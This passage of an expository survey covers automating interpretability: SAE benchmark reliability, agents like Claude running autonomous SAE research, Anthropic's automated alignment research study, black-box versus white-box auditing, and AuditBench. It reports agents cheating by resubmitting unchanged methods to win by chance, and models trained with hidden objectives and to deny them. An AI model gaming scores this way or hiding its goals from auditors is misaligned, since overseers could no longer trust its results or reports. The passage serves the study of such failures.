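Karvonen and colleagues scored over 200 autoencoders of seven designs and found that the best design depended on the measure. In the usual range of 40 to 200 active features, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight measures, including the four listed above, but were worse at reconstruction than two other designs. The original design was the worst at reconstruction, but with more than 200 active features it was the best at probing with a single feature. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and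 automatic descriptions but made absorption worse.

AutoXAI would settle such conflicts by weighting the measures. Karvonen and colleagues don't combine their measures, because any weights would be arbitrary and would hide the trade-offs. Without a combined score, a search can only return a *Pareto front*, the set of designs that no other design beats on every measure. This is less convenient than a single winner, but it lets someone who wants to remove a bias and someone who needs accurate reconstruction choose different autoencoders.

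### When the measures are unreliable

Measures can also disagree because some are noisy or wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had also worked on SAEBench, tested six of its evaluations, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five.

He first scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two autoencoders that have each had one test must differ by about

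2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 is the usual multiplier for an estimate of s from only five runs.

| Measure | Mean score | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 data sets, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
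| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 deletions, the smallest difference in scores that can be detected reliably is almost as large as the score itself. Averaging over more seeds would reduce this noise, but it can't fix a metric that measures the wrong thing. With 500 deletions, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoders worse.

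Chanin tested whether autoencoders with more accurate features score higher on each measure, using artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). He trained 35 autoencoders on these activations and added a perfect one made from the true features. The perfect autoencoder scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones, even with the usual ten deletions. With 500 deletions, autoencoders whose features were closer to the true ones tended to score lower on SCR (a rank correlation of −0.64). Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on most tasks. The artificial data contain no language, so he could not test automatic descriptions or RAVEL in this way.

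Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, which are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka autoencoders had performed best. Matryoshka autoencoders probably still have an advantage, because they lead on the other three measures and were also the best standard design on the artificial data.

Small design changes are harder to rank than large ones. When Chanin compared very different autoencoders, the measures broadly agreed on the ranking, with an average correlation of 0.44. For four variants of the Matryoshka design, the average was only 0.08. He trained each variant three times, and on several measures a different variant scored best in each set of runs. Only 7 of 34 scores showed a clear difference between the variants, and four of those seven concerned reconstruction. A program that used the other scores to choose among hundreds of small changes would mostly select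 training runs that scored well by chance.

### Agents that propose and test new methods

Artificial data with known features give a much clearer score, so they suit an automatic search. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) describes an experiment by a researcher who had helped build SynthSAEBench. He gave Claude Opus 4.6 a file of instructions and ran it in a loop. In each round, Claude proposed an idea, wrote the code, trained an autoencoder for about 20 minutes and reported the result.

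The main score was F1, which here measures whether each learned feature activates when the matching true feature does. The best published design scored 0.88. Claude reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day, with occasional hints. The 0.97 matched the score of a classifier trained directly on the true labels. The average similarity between learned and true directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

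Five changes produced this improvement. Two were already options in the researcher's code, and he had suggested one of these to Claude. A third was his own idea. Claude found the other two by reading papers from related work and adapting them without a prompt. The more important of these came from a 2010 paper on approximating sparse codes. A normal encoder W makes one guess at the active features. Claude's version looks at what the guess fails to reconstruct and corrects it once:

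z₁ = TopK(Wx), r = x − Dz₁, z₂ = TopK(Wx + 0.3Wr).

Here x is the activation, D is the dictionary, r is the part of x that the first guess missed, and TopK keeps only the largest values. The researcher had not heard of the paper. He thinks the idea would be obvious to an expert in both fields, and that such broad knowledge is a strength of language models as researchers.

With more than three corrections, reconstruction improved but the features matched the true ones less closely. *SynthSAEBench* reports the same problem in another design, whose flexible encoder learned to exploit interference between features. A search that scored only reconstruction would have selected these versions.

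The new encoder has not yet worked on a real language model. It seems to break with the factor of 0.3, and with smaller values its effect is hard to distinguish from noise. Testing one change properly on SAEBench can cost more than $1,000. The researcher suspects that Claude fitted its changes too closely to one artificial model, and plans to test them on a range of others. He also saw Claude reject an idea after a bug had kept the experiment from testing it. Claude tended to keep refining its first successes unless he pushed it to try something different.

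A stricter design appears in Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*. Their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, invent new types of readable model for tables of data. Each agent edits one Python file, tests the result and repeats, typically 50 to 200 times. One score is predictive accuracy on 65 data sets. For the other, GPT-4o reads a printed description of a fitted model and answers questions about it. If the description is

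y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01,

GPT-4o might have to work out the prediction for x₀ = 2 and x₁ = x₂ = 0, which is 5.97. A program can check the answer, so GPT-4o acts as a reader rather than a judge.

An agent could cheat by making every description contain the answers to the test questions, so Singh and colleagues used 43 tests during the search and held out 157 for afterwards. The most accurate existing model, TabPFN, passed 17% of the held-out tests. One invented model was nearly as accurate and passed 71%. Linear regression passed 69% but was much less accurate. GPT-4o rated other agents' analyses 8% to 73% higher when the agents could use ten of the invented models than when they used standard tools.

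These results are better protected against selection error than those for Claude's autoencoder, although the team still picked its examples from 467 models the agents invented. The agents designed these models for new data, so they did not find a better way to explain an existing network. The tests also measure whether GPT-4o can use a description, which suits the team's stated aim of making models interpretable to agents rather than to people.

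### Evidence from automated alignment research

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study from Anthropic, used a similar loop with better benchmarks. Its agents searched for training methods that reduce alignment failures, not for explanations of models, so the study provides evidence about automated research in general but no direct evidence about interpretability.

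The ten failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results and code.

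For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was

(new score − original score)/(1 − original score),

the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieved 0.9 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third, the ordinary average would be 0.6, but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one benchmark. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

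The best methods achieved from 26% of the possible improvement for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For every type of failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to new tests, which supports using several independent measures.

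For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The team does not regard this as a direct comparison. In 30 further runs, giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. This second comparison is more informative because the agents could experiment in both sets of runs.

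A second monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent deliberately exploited selection error by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that the results may not extend to research without good benchmarks. The caveat about benchmarks matters for interpretability because a developer of sparse autoencoders can trust SCR or TPP far less than these agents could trust their scores.

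### Can a program verify progress in interpretability?

An argument from an online forum for alignment research holds that interpretability will have suitable scores, because a program can verify progress by testing what a method lets people predict. It has four premises:

1. A successful interpretability method would help someone answer questions about a model's behaviour faster or more accurately than experiments on inputs and outputs alone. One such question is how much each worked example in a prompt contributes to the model's performance.
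2. A program can find the right answers by brute force, without any progress in interpretability. This is expensive, but it has to happen only once for each question. About 25 kinds of question might be enough.
3. A score can reward general understanding of the model. One agent develops a method and applies it to the model without knowing the test questions. A second agent then answers them with and without the result, and the score is its gain in accuracy and speed. A trick that works for one question would earn little.
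4. AI systems that match expert researchers can make steady progress on any problem with a reliable score, given enough computing power.

If all four are true, such systems will be able to improve interpretability methods without human judges.

Chen and colleagues' results support the fourth premise, at least for experiments that take half an hour. The third premise includes the main defence against selection error, since the final questions are new. The first premise is less certain. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler baselines outperform sparse autoencoders on several of their tasks. The search might likewise show that clever experiments on inputs and outputs are the best way to answer every question.

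The second premise also excludes questions that need a language model as judge, because a strong search would learn to exploit the judge's biases. But many safety questions, such as which prompts would make a model behave harmfully, need one. A method developed on questions with checkable answers might help with these too. This is more plausible for detecting deliberate underperformance than for detecting a goal that a model pursues over a much longer period than any test covers.

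Commenters on the forum replied that a program may be able to check whether an explanation is faithful but not whether a person understands it. A method that turned a model into a table of a million numbers might let the second agent predict the model's behaviour almost perfectly yet teach a person nothing, just like a complete copy of the model. The argument's proponent conceded that the result might not be interpretability in the current sense but said it could still make AI systems safer.

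An accurate table is enough for someone who only wants an early warning of bad behaviour, but a doctor who has to decide whether a medical model's reason is good needs an explanation she can understand. People are too slow to judge every method in a search with hundreds of attempts, but they could compare the few most faithful ones at the end.

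## Explaining a model without full access to its internals

Circuit searches need the subject model's weights, or at least a way to change its activations, and trained explainers need to read the activations. People outside the company that built a model seldom get this access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often have only *black-box access*, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but can't inspect the model's internals, and that developers decide who gets more. With only black-box access, an automated explainer has to work from the model's behaviour.

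### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes three other kinds of access. *Grey-box access* gives a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities of the possible outputs. *White-box access* covers all weights, activations and gradients, and allows further training of the model. *Outside-the-box access* gives information about how the developer built the model, such as its training data and documentation.

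| Access | What an explainer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Text outputs | Edit a prompt and compare the answers, or ask the model to explain itself |
| Output probabilities | Measure the effect of an edit with far fewer queries |
| Some activations | Describe neurons and features, or train a model to read activations |
| All weights, activations and gradients | Search for circuits by patching, or train the model further |
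| Training data | Trace a behaviour to the examples that taught it |

Each of the first four rows includes the ones above it. Training data is separate, since an auditor could have either the data or the weights without the other. For example, the faulty translations that made Claude answer English prompts in Russian were visible in the data.

Output probabilities save many queries. Suppose that an edit to a prompt raises the chance of the answer "yes" from 50% to 60%. An explainer that can read the probabilities needs one query for each version of the prompt. An explainer that sees only text has to sample answers, and with n answers to each version, the standard error of the difference is

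√[(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4)/n] = 0.7/√n.

It takes about 190 answers to each version before a difference of 10 points reaches the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

Developers can also permit white-box methods without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs an auditor's programs on the developer's servers, or a secure room on the developer's premises.

### One method for every model

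Christoph Molnar argues in his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* that interpretability is much easier to automate when the method doesn't depend on the model. A program that needs only inputs and outputs works equally well on a decision tree and a transformer. Engineers can replace either the model or the explainer without changing the other. A circuit search, by contrast, requires information about the model's components and how they connect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that queries run the real system, so their results show how it would behave in practice.

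Such a method can describe only how outputs depend on inputs, and only for inputs that somebody tried. The explanation therefore depends on which inputs the user or the program chooses.

LIME, one of the two methods that AutoXAI chose between, shows how this works. The simple model that it fits around one prediction is called a *local surrogate*:

g′ ∈ argmin { Σ_z π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g) : g ∈ 𝓖 }.

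Here f is the subject model, and 𝓖 is a set of simple models, usually linear. The inputs z are the altered copies of the original input. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complexity, for instance by counting features.

Suppose a bank's model approves nobody with an income of $30,000 or less and everybody with $50,000 or more, and the chance of approval rises steadily in between. An applicant earns $60,000. If LIME samples incomes between $55,000 and $65,000, the fitted line is flat and income appears not to matter. If it gives equal weight to incomes of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000, the chances of approval are 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, and the fitted line rises by 12.5 percentage points for every extra $10,000. The flat line correctly describes what a small raise would do for this applicant, while the steeper one is a fair summary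 of applicants in general. A user who sees only the slope can't tell which of these it describes.

SHAP estimates *Shapley values*, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the input features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is revealed to the model, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. Suppose the average prediction is 0.4. The prediction becomes 0.7 given only an applicant's income, 0.5 given only their savings, and 0.9 given both. Income adds 0.3 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its value is 0.35. Savings add 0.1 or 0.2, so their value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.5, the full difference between 0.9 and 0.4. With 20 features there are about a million subsets to consider, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of them.

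### An agent that may only ask questions

LIME and SHAP return numbers for one prediction. An agent can instead try to describe the whole function, and *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests how well this works when the right answer is known. Its benchmark has more than 2,000 functions, including formulas, operations on strings of letters, and language-model prompts that imitate parts of a network. One function returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. The agent can run a function on any input but can't read its code.

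GPT-4 was the best agent. Given a function that detects words about road transport, it first tried "cat", "tree", "car" and a few other words, and only "car" scored high. It then tried other vehicles and found that "bus" scored high but "boat" and "helicopter" did not. It correctly concluded that the function responds to ground transport.

GPT-4's success depended on how strictly the researchers judged its answers. Its code reproduced 33% of the numeric functions closely enough and 23% of the string functions exactly. Its written descriptions of the string functions scored 82%, but that test only required another model to pick the matching example out of three, so guessing would score 33%. Overall, GPT-4 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

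The agent also did badly when it had to think of the right inputs by itself. The table shows GPT-4's success rates when it ran its own queries, when it saw only ten examples that people had prepared (two of them relevant), and when it started from those examples and then ran queries.

| Function | Own queries | Examples only | Examples, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a concept | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
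| Relates two things, such as country and capital | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

GPT-4 tended to begin with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to *The New York Times*. The prepared examples account for the whole improvement on concepts, but queries also helped with relations, probably because the agent could use them to look for exceptions.

Exceptions were still the main weakness. Some numeric functions return noise on one interval that is 5 to 20 units long, while the agent may test values from −128 to 128. A random query lands in the shortest such interval about 2% of the time, so ten random queries all miss it 82% of the time. More queries don't always help. On one function that drops sharply between 5 and 8, GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, so its results included the drop, but it reported the drop as being between −6 and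 0.

Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, and agents now investigate real models in this way. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A language model picks out unexpected behaviour, and an agent runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each one and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

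In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B described a short piece of code wrongly in 26 of 30 responses. The code had two parameters named "max" and "min" but didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also led to the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. These results support the explanation that the misleading names caused the error.

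An investigation costs one or two dollars, and the system has produced thousands. Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured effects of the edits but don't treat the written explanations as established, because many are probably partly wrong or incomplete. Even a correct explanation of this kind identifies the names as the cause without showing which components of Gemma respond to them.

### Whether explanations help predict behaviour

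An explanation that identifies what a model responds to should help someone predict the model's answers to new questions. Researchers call this property *simulatability*, and they can use it to compare explanations when nobody knows the true mechanism.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) automatically tests whether explanations help predict a model's behavior. It uses yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas, that have no objectively right answer, so a predictor can't do well just by knowing the answer. To predict how likely a small language model is to say yes to a question, GPT-4 sees the model's answers to ten similar questions, each with an explanation. The test questions contain details that have not appeared before.

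The four kinds of explanation were the model's own reasons, a similar question that the model had answered differently, the model's attention to each word, and integrated gradients, which here estimated each word's influence on the answer. Averaged over all topics, none led to better predictions than the ten answers alone. But GPT-4 could use a good explanation, since its predictions improved when the researchers gave it explanations they knew to be true.

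Newer models explain themselves better. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then predicted its decision in a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation achieves. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error and scores 0.30. Chen and colleagues used a similar score for their agents' training methods. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37.

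This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the tests differ in more than the age of the models. Mayne and colleagues used an explanation to predict a decision about a case that differed from the one explained in at most two details. In ALMANACS, the explanations had to carry over to questions with new details. Explanations may be good guides only to cases very similar to the ones they explain.

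Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger. They infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But a model could also gain this advantage by working out afresh what it would decide in similar cases, as the trained copy of Qwen could.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which a reader who believed its explanation would not have predicted.

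### Different mechanisms with the same answers

Suppose a model answers yes or no based on ten yes-or-no facts about an applicant. There are 1,024 possible applicants. If an explainer tests 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ (about 17 million) different rules still fit every result, because the answers for the other 24 are unknown. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about such a system without further assumptions. The explainer usually assumes that the rule is simple, which is often reasonable but leads it to overlook the kind of exception that FIND's agent missed.

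Even by testing every input, an explainer could not detect some differences between models. If one model has two interchangeable routes to an answer, like edges A and B in the circuit example, and another has only one of them, both models give the same answers, so the explainer cannot tell them apart by querying them.

### Rare behaviour

Queries can also miss behaviour that is easy to recognise once it appears. If it occurs on one input in a million, the chance that n random queries all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an explainer needs

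n = ln 0.05/ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3 million queries.

At one query per second, this takes about five weeks. One example would hardly be enough to explain the behaviour, and collecting 20 would take 20 million queries on average. Yet a service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce the behaviour about 100 times a day.

An explainer can find the trigger much faster if it starts with a good guess, but its success then depends on that guess. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that black-box results are sensitive to the techniques an evaluator uses. With white-box access, a program can follow gradients towards inputs that cause the behaviour, or try to calculate the behaviour's probability from the model's structure without waiting for it to occur.

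### What attribution methods can't tell

SHAP and similar methods have a further limit that more queries don't remove. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the values of all features add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, as the Shapley values of income and savings did. It is *linear* if each feature gets the value it would have on its own whenever the model just adds up separate effects of its features. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

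The bank's model shows why completeness is a problem. With income as the only feature, the attribution has to equal the prediction minus the average. For the applicant who earns $60,000, compared with the five incomes used earlier, this is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The attribution is positive even though a raise would make no difference. Suppose a second model gives the five incomes chances of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 0.9 and 0.9. The average is still 0.7 and the attribution still 0.3, but a raise to $80,000 would now lower the applicant's chance. The attribution can't be used to tell the two models apart because it depends on incomes far from the applicant's own.

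The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user wants to know from the attribution alone whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Let a be the user's worst-case chance of being right among models where the output rises, and b the same chance among models where it falls. Then

a + b ≤ 1,

for any rule the user might adopt. Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The proof assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks are, and that the comparison group extends beyond the neighbourhood in question.

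The worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with trained networks. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at which way to change a feature and at which features don't affect the output for similar inputs. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For example, a program can raise the income in the input and check the new prediction to find out whether a raise would help.

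*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims a different limit, that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof uses the fact that several models can fit the same data equally well while relying on different features. The limit is a problem mainly for people who use a model to learn which features matter in the world, and less for those who want to explain one fixed model.

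### Asking the model

A language model can also explain its answers in words, either when asked or in the reasoning it writes before answering. Either explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. If the model changes its answer to the suggested one but never mentions the hint, its written reasoning has left out the cause of the change.

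*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models trained to reason at length acknowledged their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, and cites evidence that reasoning models are more faithful than other models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points to findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. It also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

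These findings are compatible with the positive results of Mayne and colleagues. If a model explains a loan decision by the applicant's income, the explanation may help a reader predict many other decisions, even if it omits that the model also considered the postcode. Tests of prediction measure how useful the stated explanation is, while tests with hints check for omissions, which matter more to an auditor looking for hidden influences.

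Questioning a model is least reliable when the model has learned to hide something. More generally, developers can build models so that explanations based on their outputs mislead.

### What access to internals adds

Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box access allows far more scrutiny than black-box access. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. With queries alone, she can only collect examples in which it doesn't. With access to the activations, she could train a classifier to tell from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably can't adapt its answers to the user's politics. A successful classifier wouldn't show that the model panders, since a model may represent a user's politics without acting on them. A classifier may also fail only because it is the wrong kind.

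Much of their stronger evidence is about finding inputs that make a model fail, where gradients clearly help, and about uncovering dormant abilities through further training. This evidence bears less directly on explanation. Since then, researchers have tested whether access to internals helps people or agents learn something new about a model.

In a 2025 auditing game, four teams with different access to a model tried to identify an objective that its developers had deliberately trained into it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. In another game that the paper cites, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform. A game with four teams can't separate the effect of access from the players' skill, and the same people can't repeat it once they know the answer.

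Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an agent. They gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The team then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods, producing 56 models in total. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

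With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools only queried the subject model. The most successful raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a second language model write many different texts for the subject model to continue without the usual chat format. The second had the subject model write the user's next message instead of its own (53.2%), and the third forced it to begin its reply with chosen words (51.6%). When the agent had to write the inputs for these three techniques itself, it did no better than with the chat interface.

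Tools that use a model's internals helped only on some models. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost 4 points. One tool that altered activations to make the model more honest reduced overall success to 22.3%, because the model confessed to faults it didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

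How much each tool helped depended on the hidden behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with the chat interface and in 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with the text-continuation tool. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. No internal tool helped the agent find this, but when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

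These results don't mean that an outsider with a chat window can do as well as someone with the weights. The best tools need control over the raw prompt, which a chat interface doesn't give, and they send many more queries than the agent would on its own. A better agent might also gain more from the same internals. In a model that cheats on programming tests, the agent saw features about the format of programming problems but still asked general questions about puzzles. The value of a tool also depends on the behaviour being investigated. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models and found that three internal tools all helped an agent to identify a bias about race, but altering the activations lowered the agent's score by 0.21 for a bias about age.

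AuditBench can't show whether an internal tool reveals something new or merely prompts the agent to ask a question it could have asked anyway. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects. It trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to state the true rule, some learned to state a false one, and some received no training in explanation. An explainer saw ten decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict other decisions. The table shows the explainer's accuracy in per cent, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

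| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but assuming a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

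When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they didn't, gradients and a related method, relevance patching, improved predictions by about 3 to 5 points, and the other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. This is likely because, as Zhong and colleagues found, the useful tools gave high scores to facts that affected the decision, while the others mostly detected which facts were present in the input.

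The program in the last row of the table used no internals and no language model. It assumed only that the hidden rule was a decision tree, and predicted by a vote among all the trees that fitted the ten decisions. It came within about 3 points of relevance patching in every column, so a correct assumption about the form of the rule helped almost as much as access to the weights. Internals helped most when queries were scarce. With only three decisions, relevance patching improved accuracy by about 10 points when models gave false explanations or had no training in explanation.

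Planted rules and behaviours may be unusually easy to find inside a model because they come from short, narrow training. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using natural behaviours that CHIVE had found. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change how often a behaviour occurred. They gave Opus the conversation and, in some runs, access to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

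None of the three tools improved Opus's predictions on either of two subject models. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after another model had searched overnight for better prompts and settings. The tools influenced the predictions, but they misled Opus or left out the relevant information about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the detail that the edit would change and the behaviour, without connecting them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated that the detail caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

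All three tools only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and other ways of changing the internals, because a predictor that could use them might come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their test therefore doesn't measure how much an explainer gains from intervening, which circuit searches rely on.

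## Building a formal explanation while the model is trained

Most of the searches described so far start with a finished model that wasn't trained to be easy to explain. Alex Flint argues in *Search versus design* (2020) that explaining a finished object is harder than designing one to be explainable. Engineers who design a car divide it into parts, such as the engine and the transmission, and keep each part simple enough to describe in a manual. If a part becomes too complicated to describe, they can change it, whereas someone explaining a finished object can change only the description. Biologists still don't fully understand trees after centuries of study, while programmers have built search engines with billions of lines of code in a few years.

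Training by gradient descent has no step that reorganises a network into parts that are easy to describe. Flint expects most networks that do a task well to be tangled inside, because the training score doesn't penalise tangles. His example is a network that learns to sort lists of whole numbers. A programmer can generate unlimited training examples and knows exactly what the right answers are. But every test set has a longest list and a largest number, so passing doesn't show that the network will sort longer lists or larger numbers correctly. Before trusting the network with people's lives, the programmer would want to take it apart and understand each piece.

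Flint relies on engineering practice and reports no experiments. He proposes automating design so that computers would produce systems together with simple and accurate accounts of their parts, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to do this. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, would instead keep ordinary training and build an explanation while the model is trained. ARC also drops the requirement that people be able to read the explanation.

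### Why the search might be affordable

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, argued for this plan in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022). He wants explanations that can tell apart two reasons for the same behaviour. For example, a model might predict that a security camera will show a smiling face because a person will be standing in front of it, or because someone will tamper with the camera so that it shows a picture of a face.

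His argument starts from a simple version with four steps:

1. Suppose that researchers have a formal definition of an explanation and a program that checks candidates against it. Finding an explanation is then a well-posed search problem, with a score that a program can compute.
2. Suppose also that the explanation needs no more parameters than the model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so an explanation of why it tends to use "happy" and "smile" together would need at most 175 billion.
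3. Finding the explanation then costs no more than finding the model.
4. A program can therefore learn the explanation in parallel with training.

The third step is easiest to see for random guessing. If a model takes n bits to specify, finding it by guessing bits at random takes about 2ⁿ guesses. Finding an explanation of m bits takes about 2ᵐ. With n = 20 and m = 15, the model takes about a million guesses and the explanation about 33,000. This comparison assumes that checking an explanation takes no more compute than testing a model.

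Developers don't find models by random guessing, so Christiano extends the argument to local search, which makes small random changes to a model and keeps the ones that improve it. After each change to the model, it must be possible to update the explanation with a change of the same size or smaller. He thinks an argument that covers local search could very plausibly cover gradient descent too, but he doesn't prove it.

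### Gliders in the Game of Life

Christiano himself finds a counterexample to the second step in the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives the next round if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. He estimates that these rules fit into perhaps 200 bits. But simple rules can produce complicated patterns, and a regularity in the grid might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Recording whether each of those cells is alive takes 250 bits, so the explanation is larger than the model. Random guessing would take 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as long to find the pattern as to find the rules. Such patterns can be arbitrarily large.

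To repair the argument, he claims instead that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding *and running* the model. A *glider*, for example, is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Gliders can connect events in distant parts of a grid that starts out random, but they can have a large effect only if they often form by chance. Suppose that some pattern forms in one random patch in a million, and the model simulates a billion patches. The pattern will form about 1,000 times, and a search through a few million random patches will probably find it. The search would miss a pattern that forms in one patch in 10¹⁵, but such a pattern would almost never affect the simulation.

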